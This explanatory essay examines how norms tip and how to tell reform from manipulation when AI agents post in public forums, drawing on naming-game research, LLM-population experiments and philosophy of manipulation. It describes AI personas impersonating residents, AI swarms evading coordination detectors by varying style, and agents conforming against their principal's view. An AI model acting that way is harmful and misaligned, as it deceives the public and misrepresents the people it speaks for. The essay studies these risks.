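# Distinguishing legitimate norm change from manipulation when AI agents take part in public discourse

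## What is norm change, and what do AI agents add to it?

Norm change happens when a group of people comes to treat as unacceptable something it used to accept, or the reverse. Norms about slavery, smoking in company and the exclusion of women from the vote all changed in this way. The change often starts with a committed minority, which promotes one position and never gives it up. Reformers have worked this way, and so have companies and governments that paid people to pose as concerned citizens. Most people would call the reformers' work legitimate and the paid campaigns manipulation, which roughly means influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. Telling reform from manipulation was already hard when every speaker was human, and it gets harder when AI agents, which are AI systems that act over many steps, post,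 reply and organise in public.

### Norms and conventions

People use the word "norm" for laws, habits, fashions and moral rules. In *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines social norms more narrowly, by what people expect of each other. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know the rule and prefer to follow it on condition that they believe both that enough others follow it (which she calls an empirical expectation) and that enough others think they ought to follow it (a normative expectation). For some people, the second belief matters only if the others might punish a breach, with anything from gossip to ostracism. Someone who would keep telling the truth in a town full of liars is following a personal moral rule, which Bicchieri would not count as a social norm.

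A small game shows why expectations carry so much weight. Take two neighbours, Anna and Ben, who can each clear their leaves with a rake or with a petrol leaf blower. The blower is quick for its owner and miserable for everyone in earshot. With the payoffs from Bicchieri's own example (higher is better, Anna's number first), their situation looks like this:

| | Ben rakes | Ben blows |
|---|---|---|
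| Anna rakes | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Anna blows | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Anna does better with the blower whatever Ben does. She gets 4 instead of 3 if he rakes, and 1 instead of 0 if he uses the blower. Ben reasons the same way, so both use the blower and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by raking. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose the street has a norm against blowers, and Anna believes that Ben will rake and that he thinks she should too. On Bicchieri's account, this changes how she ranks the outcomes. She most prefers that they both rake, then that they both blow, then that she blows while Ben rakes, and least that she rakes while Ben blows. If Ben ranks them the same way, there are now two stable outcomes, everyone rakes or everyone blows, and which one the street ends up in depends on what the neighbours expect. So anyone who can change what Anna believes about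 her neighbours can change what she does, without giving her a new reason to dislike leaf blowers.

A convention is a simpler kind of shared regularity, such as a common name for a thing. People follow it because they benefit from coordinating, and empirical expectations are enough to sustain it. Bicchieri gives the example of a trader who signals with her fingers on the floor of a stock exchange. If she invents her own signs, nobody blames her, but she fails to buy any shares. Conventions can become social norms, often when breaking them starts to hurt other people. They can also become norms because people come to value them. Bicchieri describes a group whose members routinely avoid smoking before anyone disapproves of it. Once they do disapprove, an occasional smoker faces the blame of the whole group.

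Applying evidence about conventions to social norms therefore requires some care. Nobody has a selfish reason to keep using the old word for a thing once everyone else has switched, whereas a man with a large lawn has a selfish reason to keep his leaf blower even if everyone else gives theirs up.

### How a norm changes

In *Social Norms and Social Roles*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1996) called people who set out to change social norms "norm entrepreneurs" and argued that they can draw on hidden dissent. People hide their private judgments when dissent is risky, so a norm that looks solid may have little real support. A small shock makes it safer to speak up, and those who do make it safer for others, a process Sunstein calls a norm bandwagon. Past a tipping point, adhering to the old norm draws disapproval. Sunstein calls the rapid shift a norm cascade, and his examples include the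 attack on apartheid in South Africa and the fall of Communism.

A campaign can set off a cascade by revealing opinions that people had kept to themselves, or by making people think that an opinion hardly anyone holds is common. The two may feel the same to those who go along. *The Rules We Live By* makes a similar point about fashion: the impression of a critical mass often tips people, whether or not one exists, and a small, loud group may be enough to create it. A cascade also doesn't prove that everyone had secretly agreed all along, since some people will have come round only because the old view became risky to voice.

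In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) place entrepreneurs and cascades in a three-stage life cycle. They wrote about norms among states, but note that legal scholars had found much the same process within countries. In the first stage, emergence, norm entrepreneurs try to persuade a critical mass of states, usually from an organisation that gives them information and access to an audience. In the second, the cascade, other states adopt the norm largely because their peers have, since they want to look legitimate, to belong, and to think well of themselves. In the third, internalisation, people take the norm so much for granted that they stop discussing it.

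Women's suffrage spread this way. The Seneca Falls Convention, an early meeting for women's rights in the United States, was held in 1848, but it took until 1930 for twenty countries, about a third of those that then existed, to give women the vote. All of them did so under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. Some 48 more countries followed within twenty years, including some where no domestic movement was pressing for it.

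As well as arguing calmly, the suffrage campaigners chained themselves to fences, went on hunger strike, broke the windows of government buildings and refused to pay taxes. Finnemore and Sikkink think these tactics were deliberate, since people who challenge a standard of proper behaviour may have to behave improperly to do it. They add that this kind of persuasion draws on feeling and empathy as well as facts. A test that allowed only calm reasoning would probably exclude the suffrage campaigners as well as frauds.

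The life cycle has limits as a guide. Many norms never reach a tipping point; a powerful temperance campaign by many of the same people failed to. Finnemore and Sikkink also admit that nobody had yet explained why norms tip or how to predict it. More important for telling reform from manipulation, a norm can pass through all three stages whether or not it is good. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that people who promote a norm never think it is bad, and that norms of racial superiority were once powerful because enough people thought them right.

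### Bots, agents and the people behind them

A social bot is a social media account run wholly or partly by software. Researchers have never agreed on a definition. *Exploring social bots* (2024) collects several, ranging from any account under software control to a program that mimics people and perhaps changes their behaviour. The broad sense is more useful because it leaves open whether a bot deceives anyone. Older bots followed scripts. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) describes how bots that run on large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, write personal posts that fit the conversation.

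An AI agent does more than produce fluent text. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) considers long-running systems that remember past interactions and adapt their behaviour over time. An agent with its own forum account is also a social bot in the broad sense, but a simple social bot, such as a script that posts the weather every morning, is not an agent. Some agents already use Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network just for AI agents, where they open accounts, post and interact without a direct human intermediary. *How to Model AI Agents as Personas?* (2026) draws on 41,300 posts from the site.

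An agent's principal is the person or organisation it speaks for. Its persona is the identity the account speaks under, whether true or invented. Engineers also use "persona" for the description that steers a language model, and *LLM-enabled Social Agents* (2026) includes traits, values, goals and commitments in that description. The same text can serve as both description and public identity. For example, "Retired nurse, lives on Mill Lane, hates noise" shapes what the model writes, but as a public profile it misleads the neighbours if no such nurse exists.

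Astroturfing is an organised campaign disguised as the spontaneous action of ordinary people. The word comes from a brand of artificial grass and plays on "grassroots". *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022) defines online political astroturfing as a hidden campaign in which a political actor imitates genuine citizens by giving others an incentive to spread information. Willing participants can carry out such a campaign without any software.

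### What AI agents change

Schoch and colleagues argue that influence campaigns leave detectable patterns partly because of principal–agent problems, the difficulty of getting hired people to do a job the way their employer wants. Software removes much of that difficulty and most of the wage bill. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) expect that a single operator could run a "swarm" of thousands of AI personas that keep lasting identities, work towards a shared aim in different tones, and adjust to how people respond. Much of the paper is a forecast based on what the technology allows. But even without thousands of personas, the basic change is that one principal can now speak through as many voices as it likes.

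These voices also don't get tired. Schroeder and colleagues stress that a swarm can be present around the clock, settle into a community and gradually shift its talk over a long period. It seems at least as important that tireless agents make persistence harder to interpret. Among humans, persistence was a fair sign of conviction. Suffragettes risked prison and ruin, and onlookers could infer something about how much they cared from the fact that they kept going. An agent that never gives up its position may be following one line in its instructions, and onlookers who take its stubbornness as a sign of conviction will misread it.

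The same model also serves people on every side of a debate. A resident may ask an assistant to draft a defence of leaf blowers while her neighbour asks the same model for the case against them. If the model leans slightly one way, that lean can enter both drafts, though neither person asked for it. Leibo and colleagues observe that norms sometimes change through strategy and sometimes through something closer to accidental drift. They also point to simulations in which AI agents interacted and small, hard-to-foresee biases from the models' training grew into a larger bias across the whole group. A town's residents can ignore their assistants and may well behave differently from simulated agents, but the simulations suggest how opinion could shift without a norm entrepreneur behind it.

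### A town argues about leaf blowers

Suppose a town has an online forum with 200 active accounts, and there is a debate on it about whether petrol leaf blowers should become socially unacceptable. The outcome would affect what neighbours think of people who use one, but not the law. The new rule would compete with an older one, that what people do on their own lawn is their own business. The debate could run in five ways, with 200 accounts on the forum in each.

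- Case A: 50 residents organise openly. They hold a meeting, agree on what they want and argue for it under their own names.
- Case B: a company that sells battery-powered blowers runs 50 AI personas that pose as residents.
- Case C: a campaign group runs one AI agent, with a label that says what it is and whom it speaks for.
- Case D: 50 residents each send a labelled AI agent to speak for them, perhaps because they work nights or write poorly in the town's language. Schroeder and colleagues allow that tools of this sort, with clear disclosure and no impersonation, might widen civic participation.
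- Case E: 50 residents use AI assistants to follow the forum and help them write for it. All the assistants run on one model, and they drift to the same view of leaf blowers though nobody asked them to.

Cases A, B, D and E each involve 50 of the forum's 200 accounts. The number of people or organisations that decided to campaign is 50 in A, one in B, 50 in D and zero in E. Case C involves one account and one person or organisation that decided to campaign. Accepting A and condemning B may turn out to be right, but the reason can't be how the forum looks, because A and B can look the same.

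In both A and B, a resident with no strong view reads the forum and finds 50 local-sounding names complaining about noise and fumes. The arguments may be identical, and true. She comes away with the same belief about how many of her neighbours disapprove, and on Bicchieri's account a norm rests on beliefs of this kind. She can hear for herself whether fewer blowers are running, but she has to rely on the forum to judge her neighbours' disapproval.

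Timing and wording are of limited help in distinguishing real residents from AI personas. Residents who met on Tuesday might all post on Wednesday, half of them pasting from the same leaflet. Schroeder and colleagues concede that malicious AI coordination is hard to tell from genuine grassroots coordination, which often comes in bursts. Detectors generally look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent, but AI personas can vary their slang and posting hours, so the real residents could easily look more artificial than the company's personas. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) also warns that operators could combine identity cues until a persona passes for a member of the in-group. In a town, that might take only a street name and a complaint about parking.

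Motive doesn't clearly separate the cases either. The company wants to sell blowers, but its staff may sincerely think the petrol ones are a menace, and one of the organisers in A may run a gardening business that uses only rakes.

The difference between A and B lies outside the forum. A has 50 people who hold the view, while B has a company with a budget. Anyone can meet the 50 people, and they would presumably still hold the view if the campaign ran out of money. A sceptical neighbour in a small town could discover this difference by knocking on a few doors. On a platform with millions of accounts, she would have to rely on the operator to disclose it or the platform to detect it.

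## How can a committed minority overturn a norm?

On the leaf-blower forum, the residents who organise openly hold a quarter of the accounts, and so does the company with its invented personas. Whether a quarter is enough to change the norm depends on how the other 150 people respond to what they read. Researchers have mostly studied that response with a game in which players have to agree on a name, which is much simpler than a moral argument.

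### The naming game

Baronchelli (2017) describes the standard version of the naming game. Each player starts with an empty list of names for the same object. At every step, two players are chosen at random, one to speak and one to listen. The speaker picks a random name from her list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the listener already has that name, both players delete all their other names. If he doesn't, he adds it to his list.

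Suppose Anna knows a face only as Mary and Ben knows it only as Emma. Anna says "Mary", so Ben now knows both names for the face. If the next speaker he listens to also says "Mary", he drops "Emma", but if that speaker says "Emma", he drops "Mary". Converting someone therefore takes at least two conversations, and hearing the old name just once after the first can undo it.

Groups in this game reach agreement even though no player is trying to bring it about. Players with both names on their lists are more likely to meet someone from the larger camp next, so that camp grows, and a large population ends up with one name.

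A committed player always says the same name and never changes her list. *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) calculates how long a committed minority would need to convert everyone else, if they all start with the old name. The minority always wins eventually, however small it is, because nobody can convert its members and a long enough run of luck will convert everyone else. But when the minority is below about 10% of the population, the expected time grows exponentially with population size, so in a large population it would in practice never win. Above 10%, the time grows only with the logarithm of population size, so even in a large population the minority wins soon. *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game* (2014) puts the threshold more exactly at 9.79% for a population in which anyone can meet anyone.

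The change at the threshold is abrupt. Just below it, the population settles with about 65% of people still knowing only the old name, but just above it that state no longer exists and the old name dies out.

In this model, the number of voices matters far more than patience. AI agents don't tire, but patience alone helps them little because waiting for luck to overturn a norm works only in small groups.

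### Why there is a threshold

A toy model shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose that a fraction p of a large population is committed to a new name. Everyone else remembers their last five partners and uses whichever name most of those partners used. If a share x of the population currently uses the new name, the chance that at least three of five random partners used it is

f(x) = 10x³ − 15x⁴ + 6x⁵

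When half the population uses the new name, the chance that a person has met it at least three times in five is also one half. When a smaller share uses it, the chance is lower than that share. At 15%, for example, fewer than 3% of people will have met the new name that often, so majority rule helps preserve the old one.

Once everyone has met five new partners, the share using the new name is p + (1 − p)f(x), the committed people plus the converts. The share stops changing when this equals the previous share, so x = p + (1 − p)f(x). The table follows two campaigns from the start, ignoring random variation. In a population of 200, they would have 30 and 34 committed members.

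| Rounds of five meetings | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share using the new name, 15% committed | 15% | 19% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Share using the new name, 17% committed | 17% | 25% | 27% | 33% | 40% | 85% |

The smaller campaign stalls near 20%, where the few converts it makes only replace those who drift back. The larger one grows slowly for twenty rounds, then spreads to almost everyone in the next ten. The threshold campaign size is about 16.5%. Above it, the equation has no solution below x = 1, so the change continues toward that point. Watching only the share of users would give little warning, because the two campaigns are only seven percentage points apart after ten rounds.

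How large a committed minority must be to overturn a norm depends heavily on how people respond to what they have seen, which *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024) treats as the key factor. In the naming game, a person who knows both names drops the old one after hearing the new one just once more, so a committed minority of 10% is enough. In the toy model, people switch only when the new convention makes up a majority of what they remember, so the minority must reach 16.5%.

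### What happened when people played

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, ran a version of the game with real people. They recruited 194 players online and split them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired players at random and showed both partners the same picture of a face, and each partner typed a name for it. Each player gained ten cents if the names matched and lost ten cents if they didn't. Players then saw their partner's answer, but they didn't know who their partner was or how large the group was.

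Each group soon settled on one name. Confederates, who followed the experimenters' instructions, then began entering a different name and kept using it until the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 21% or less of the players, an average of 6% of the others were using the new name by the final round. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, most of the others adopted it. In one matched pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more confederate than the minority that failed.

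The result fitted a model much like the toy one, in which people use the name they have encountered most often in their last 12 interactions. Centola and colleagues found that this rule correctly predicted about 80% of players' choices. In the model, the threshold for a large population is about 24%. It rises with the length of people's memories, from a little over 10% if they remember only their last four interactions to about 40% if they remember a hundred.

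The experiment used only ten groups, and the 25% figure depends on its particular set-up. Centola and colleagues say they don't expect it to be universal. The experiment is better evidence that a tipping point exists among real people than that it falls at 25%. Earlier evidence consisted of models and observers' accounts of past changes.

The players in this experiment had no way to identify the confederates among them. A later review, *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), describes the confederates as computer bots, although the original paper does not. Because the confederates were hidden, the experiment looks more like the blower company's campaign than the residents' open meeting. But it is evidence about how both could work, because the players responded to the answers they saw and knew nothing about who gave them.

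### When one option has an advantage

Now suppose that matching on the new name earns twice the reward of matching on the old one. In the toy model, a person then switches after seeing the new name two times in five, because two chances at the double reward are worth more than three at the single reward. The threshold falls from 16.5%, when the rewards are equal, to about 3%. A person returns to the old name only after seeing it four times in five, so a group that wanted to restore it would need about 40% of the population.

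Centola and colleagues found the same asymmetry in simulations of their own model. A minority of under 10% could establish the new option when people liked it twice as much as the old one. A committed minority could still overturn the old option when people liked that one twice as much, if the minority was large enough.

Such an advantage can arise in populations of language models even when every option earns the same reward. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of agents, usually 24 copies of one model, play a naming game with letters of the alphabet. Each agent saw its last few interactions and had to predict the best next choice. The groups reached shared conventions on their own. When the researchers then added committed agents, the share needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2%, about one agent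 in a population of 48, to 67%, a majority. In one model's population, a stronger convention replaced a weak one without any committed agents.

The advantage was hard to see in any single agent. With no history to go on, agents running on one of the Llama models chose between Q and M almost evenly, so a safety test of one agent in its first round would have found no bias. After two failed rounds in which an agent had played M and then Q, it chose M 85% of the time, but after two failed rounds in which it had played Q and then M, it chose Q only 45% of the time. These asymmetries built up over repeated meetings until most groups ended on M.

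Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, extended this work to very large populations by measuring how four models choose after every possible short history and calculating the group's behaviour from those choices. The words in the main experiment were names of emotions. In the population based on a DeepSeek model, a committed group of 3% could move everyone from "sadness" to "joy", while the reverse took more than 63%. All the words earned the same reward in the game, so this difference came from the model's learned habits and not from "joy" being a better answer.

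Each pair of words has its own threshold, so a population that resists a direct change from one word to another may still make the change through a third. Using an intermediate word sometimes lowered the number of committed agents required, and occasionally made an otherwise impossible change possible. Fewer than 10% of routes with one intermediate word reduced the total commitment needed, but these routes mean that no single number measures how firmly a convention holds. Anyone who manages a population of agents should therefore test its conventions against more than the one alternative they fear.

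Flint and colleagues point to research on female genital cutting in Somalia, which examined whether a milder intermediate practice could help people abandon the established one. But the intermediate practice could itself become entrenched.

These figures describe language models, and Ashery and colleagues don't offer their agents as stand-ins for people. The agents also remembered only three to five interactions, which would tend to make their conventions fragile if the agents use memory in anything like the way Centola's model assumes. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) also cautions more broadly that language models still behave inconsistently in social simulations.

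### People and agents in the same group

The evidence closest to a shared forum comes from *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). People and AI agents described the same abstract shape to one another in random pairs over 40 rounds. The group started with no convention and no fixed list of words to choose from. The researchers measured how similar the descriptions had become by the end.

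When an eighth of the group were agents, members agreed about 8% more closely than in an all-human group, and largely followed human conventions. When a third were agents, agreement fell by 23%, as neither side fully adapted to the other. When three quarters were agents, agreement recovered, but members now followed the agents' conventions. Groups led by people used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while those led by agents listed triangles and squares.

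These agents weren't strictly committed, since they adapted somewhat to their partners. When Chen and colleagues told them to hold more firmly to their own wording, in groups that were one-third agents, agreement fell by a further 10% or so, though the agents gained more influence over the ideas in the final descriptions. In Centola's groups, by contrast, committed minorities above 25% won the others over. One likely reason for the difference is that Centola's players only had to switch from one short name to another, while the people in Chen's groups had their own descriptions to defend.

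People at first resisted wording from partners they thought were AI, but increasingly went along with it as it came to look like the group's norm. Labeling an AI agent might therefore slow its influence without stopping it, especially once other people start repeating what it says.

### From names to opinions

Two simulations come closer to public argument, although the "people" in both are language models. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) based 200 simulated people on the histories of Reddit users and let them discuss political topics for 50 rounds. They then repeated the discussions with 80 additional agents that all argued against the initial majority. Compared with the runs without these agents, the share of simulated people on the agents' side ended 33.2 percentage points higher on capitalism, 21.5 on Brexit, 12.5 on abortion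 and 0.5 on feminism.

The number of agents mattered here as well. On abortion, 5 or 20 agents made no detectable difference, and the effect first appeared with 40, a sixth of all participants. It is less clear why one topic was so much easier to shift than another. He and colleagues suggest that opinion on capitalism moved so far because the consensus on it was weak. But without the agents, 89% of the simulated people had ended up favouring capitalism, a larger majority than on abortion or feminism. The size of the majority therefore doesn't explain what protected the majority view on feminism.

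*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) studied pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a norm but go along with it because each believes the others support it. Sunstein's norm entrepreneurs draw on this hidden dissent. Each simulated group had 20 agents, 16 of them instructed to oppose a policy privately. In one of the 100 scenarios, a neighbourhood association plans to phase out petrol leaf blowers. The private opponents worry about the cost but hear only enthusiasm at meetings.

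Across eight models, 64% to 94% of the private opponents didn't voice their opposition in the discussion. YS then added a message from a dissenter who admitted to serious concerns and asked whether anyone else felt the same. Conformity fell by fewer than ten points in six of the eight models, but GPT-4o stood out with a drop from 87% to 58%. Conformity seems to be more fragile in human groups. YS cites studies in which people quickly changed their behaviour once they learned what others really thought. In GPT-4o's groups, by contrast, news of a poll showing that 80% were opposed set off fewer cascades than a vague remark that several people shared the dissenter's concerns.

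The conformity figures need some care because the scoring looked for keywords and counted a neutral statement as conformity, and the original instructions told the opponents to try to fit in. Conformity still ranged from 52% to 92% without that instruction or any hint about what others thought. The two simulations don't contradict each other, since a lone dissenter with one message has much less influence than 80 agents posting round after round. The conformity result is awkward for residents who send agents to speak for them. An agent that knows a resident's objection and still goes along with the group would make the apparent consensus more false.

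### Do moral norms tip in the same way?

Xie and colleagues say that their model suits situations in which people lose little by changing their opinions, or change them without deliberating. Boleslaw Szymanski, a co-author, went further in publicity for the paper, telling Communications of the ACM that the result held for political views as well as for the choice between a PC and a Mac. Norms vary more than his claim suggests. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) gives examples ranging from British or American spelling to footbinding in rural China, and people had far more at stake in footbinding than in spelling.

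The most obvious difference between naming games and a norm like raking is that people's interests affect whether they follow the norm. A man who only wants his lawn cleared quickly won't start raking however many of his neighbours do, though their disapproval might persuade him if he minds it. Joining in the disapproval takes little effort, so naming games probably describe what people say on the forum better than what they do in their gardens. A campaign could change what people say first, and some would then change how they garden because of what neighbours believe about one another.

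Old norms also have committed defenders. *Evolution of opinions on social networks* (2011) studies the naming game with rival groups that never switch. In the toy model, if 10% of the population will never give up the old name, the threshold for the new one rises from 16.5% to about 18.4%. With 20%, it rises to about 21.4%. The increase is modest because there is still a large uncommitted group that adopts whichever name it sees most. But the defenders keep the old name from disappearing completely.

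Naming-game models have a harder time accounting for reasons. Someone who accepts an argument about fumes doesn't need to hear it from three neighbours in five, and she needn't change her mind back when the neighbours do. She may also start making the argument herself. Naming games usually fix the size of the committed group at the start, but a reform movement grows largely by persuading people to join. A company that runs personas can enlarge its committed group by paying for more accounts, without persuading anyone. The models represent both kinds of growth only as a change in p, the committed share of the population, so they omit a difference that matters a great deal when judging a campaign.

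Accounts based on a minority's critical size also leave out governments. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) notes that during the COVID-19 pandemic, laws on social distancing sometimes changed before the informal norms did. A norm can therefore change without any minority having reached a critical size.

Estimates of the minority needed outside the laboratory vary widely. Ashery and colleagues cite proposals of 30% to 40% for conventions about gender in corporate leadership, and of as little as 0.3% for some linguistic and social changes. Given this range, nobody should tell the town with confidence whether 40 or 50 accounts out of 200 would be enough.

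The numbers don't carry over to moral norms, but the mechanism still matters for them because nothing in it checks whether the new norm is better. People's preferences do affect the outcome. In the simulations of *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (2026), a more convenient norm could prevail on a small advantage when people weren't very conformist, while stronger conformism protected the old one. But a norm that is convenient for the people who adopt it can harm others. A committed minority can also overcome people's preferences, as it did in Centola's simulations when everyone else liked the old option twice as much. So whether a campaign succeeds is poor evidence of whether its norm is right. In Centola's experiment, the confederates who failed were promoting names just as good as the ones that won.

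## What makes an attempt to influence someone manipulative?

To judge a campaign, we have to look at how it influences people as well as whether it succeeds. Suppose Anna wants Ben to give up his petrol leaf blower. She could tell him how loud it is at her window and leave him to think about it. This is rational persuasion, which uses reasons and evidence that the listener can examine and reject. She could also threaten to slash his tyres, which is coercion. In between, she could exaggerate the noise, make him feel guilty, nag him every weekend or hint that the whole street has begun to avoid him.

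The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists many tactics like these last four, all of which people commonly call manipulation. But not all influence that falls between rational persuasion and coercion is manipulation. A man who wears a suit to a job interview gives the interviewer almost no evidence of what he is usually like, yet hardly anyone would say he is manipulating her. Philosophers have proposed different accounts of what sets manipulation apart, and each handles some of Anna's options better than others.

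### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. An experiment described at the start of Sunstein's *Manipulation* fits this definition well. For a week in 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users to see whether the emotions they displayed would change. Some saw fewer posts with positive words, and others saw fewer with negative words. A user who felt gloomier that week could hardly have traced the feeling to the experiment, so she couldn't decide to discount it.

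Guilt trips are the standard counterexample to the hidden-influence account. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows one from Anne Barnhill. A father who wants his daughter to cancel a trip to New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She may see exactly what he is doing and still cancel. A defender of the account can reply that she was able to weigh his pressure like any other consideration, so he merely moved her with a bad reason. This reply saves the definition only by denying that a blatant guilt trip is manipulative, which most people would find odd.

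Klenk also argues that if manipulation has to stay hidden, whether it happened depends on the victim. Suppose one reader of the leaf-blower forum guesses that the retired nurse on Mill Lane doesn't exist, and another reader believes in her. On this account, the company manipulated only the second reader, though it did the same thing to both. Klenk worries that governments would then teach the public to spot tricks when they should be restraining the people who play them. Counting failed attempts to hide an influence as well would solve the problem, but he notes that Susser and colleagues reject that change.

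### Bypassing reason

Another idea is that manipulation bypasses the listener's reason. The clearest case is subliminal advertising as people usually imagine it, where a message flashes by too fast to notice and viewers buy a drink without thinking about it. Real subliminal advertising probably doesn't work like that, and neither does most manipulation. If bypassing reason means involving no deliberation at all, Anna's nagging doesn't qualify, since Ben has every weekend to think it over.

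An account that treats any non-rational influence as manipulation covers too much. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs may influence smokers without telling them anything new, and someone who asks "How would you like it if he did that to you?" appeals to feeling as much as to fact. Neither is obviously manipulative. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds that people often take a trustworthy person's word without working through the evidence, and that this isn't sinister either.

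The philosopher Massimo Renzo has a more promising version. He thinks a manipulator uses the victim's reasoning and makes it go wrong, instead of bypassing it. This fits the forum better, because a resident who reads 50 posts against petrol blowers and concludes that many of her neighbours object is reasoning sensibly, and the company relies on her doing so. But it is hard to say which reasons count, since what is prudent for her, what is morally right and what makes sense given her beliefs can differ.

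### Trickery

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) holds that to manipulate people is to try to make their states of mind fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs, desires and emotions can each fall short in their own way. A belief does so if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if someone dwells on something that matters little to the choice.

Iago, the villain of Shakespeare's *Othello*, is the model case of a manipulator. He leaves Othello with false beliefs, groundless suspicions and a wild jealousy. The account also covers tricks that involve no false statements. For example, whenever leaf blowers come up, a campaigner might mention the one that caught fire. Readers may then worry about fires when the real problem is noise.

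Peer pressure is harder for this account to explain. If teenagers tell a friend that they will drop him unless he smokes, and mean it, his belief that they will is true and his fear is reasonable, but most people would say they are manipulating him.

Philosophers who favour the trickery account also disagree about whose standards determine whether a state of mind is faulty. Noggle's early version counts an influence as manipulative if the influencer regards the resulting state of mind as faulty, while other versions require that it actually be faulty. Suppose a resident sincerely spreads a false rumour that petrol blowers cause deafness in dogs. She has made an honest mistake on the first version, but may have manipulated her readers on the second. The choice matters more for AI agents, because it is much easier to check whether a claim is false than whether an agent regards it as false.

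### Pressure

Some philosophers count pressure that falls short of coercion as manipulation. In an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes clear that she will be upset if her patient refuses a drug. He isn't convinced he needs it, but he takes it to stay on good terms with her. He could have refused, though it would have been awkward.

Much manipulation, like Iago's, involves no pressure, so most defenders of this view claim only that pressure is enough to make an influence manipulative. Even this claim is too strong for judging changes in norms, because social norms depend partly on the prospect of disapproval. If all such pressure were manipulative, Ben's neighbours would be manipulating him simply by having a norm, whether old or new.

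Joel Rudinow, who wrote one of the first philosophical papers on manipulation, suggested a narrower rule, that pressure is manipulative only when it targets a supposed weakness that will leave the person unable to resist. Under this rule, Anna can tell Ben that she disapproves of his blower, but she may not single him out because he is lonely and exploit his fear of losing the few friends he has.

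### Indifference to reasons

In Klenk's own account, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons the person may have for doing so. He first called this carelessness, but later changed the term to indifference because manipulation is often planned with great care.

In automated testing of web pages, for example, a company shows visitors several versions of a page and keeps whichever one sells most. Nobody needs to know why the winning version works. It might explain the product more clearly or make the cancel button hard to find, and the company would keep it either way.

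An obvious objection is that this makes many people manipulators, including most of the advertising industry and parents who get a toddler into a coat by making a game of it. Klenk accepts this implication. He treats manipulation as a neutral description and leaves open when it is wrong. This is consistent, but it means that calling a campaign manipulative no longer settles whether anyone should object to it.

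The account may also cover too little. Suppose a zealot sincerely wants the town to understand the evidence about fumes, and invents 50 residents because people will read the evidence only if it seems to come from neighbours. He cares about revealing reasons and chose his method for that purpose. He therefore seems not to be a manipulator by Klenk's definition, although he has deceived everyone on the forum.

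Klenk's account is most useful where the speaker is open about who it is. In Case C, a campaign group runs one labelled AI agent. If the group has told the agent to use whatever wording gets the most people to sign a pledge, the group is acting manipulatively on Klenk's view, even though the agent is labelled. Readers know from the label who is speaking, but not how the agent chose its words.

Each account has convincing counterexamples, and some philosophers have stopped looking for a single definition. Felicia Ackerman argues that no feature on the usual list, such as deception or pressure, is necessary or sufficient for manipulation. Barnhill has suggested that, for many practical purposes, finding the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether it is objectionable matters more than agreeing on a definition. That seems the best approach to public campaigns. The complaint about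 invented neighbours concerns deception and the one about a guilt trip concerns pressure, so a remedy for one may not address the other.

### When do anger and shame help?

Reform movements have relied heavily on emotion, so a definition that treated every emotional appeal as manipulation would condemn most of those movements. Noggle's idea that an emotion can suit its situation is more helpful than contrasting feeling with reason.

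Suppose Anna writes on the forum that the leaf blower next door wakes her baby at seven every Saturday, and a reader who had never thought about the matter becomes angry. The reader's anger has helped her see a reason, because it has drawn her attention to a real burden that one neighbour imposes on another. If she learned that the baby sleeps through the noise, she would have grounds to calm down. Now suppose a post says that people who use petrol blowers hate children. She may become just as angry, but this time the anger has replaced a reason, because she has learned nothing about leaf blowers and no fact about them would give her grounds to calm down.

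The strength of the feeling also matters. Half an hour of noise is a good reason to be annoyed with Ben, but not to hate him. A campaign that stirs up hatred over it exaggerates, just as it would by publishing an inflated decibel figure.

Shame works in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative if what they want to do is seriously wrong. If Ben knows his neighbour works nights and still runs his blower under her window, he has something to be ashamed of, and being told so may make him think about her sleep for the first time. But if he gives in only to stop people staring at him, and couldn't say what was wrong with using the blower, then shame has changed his behaviour without his seeing any reason for the change.

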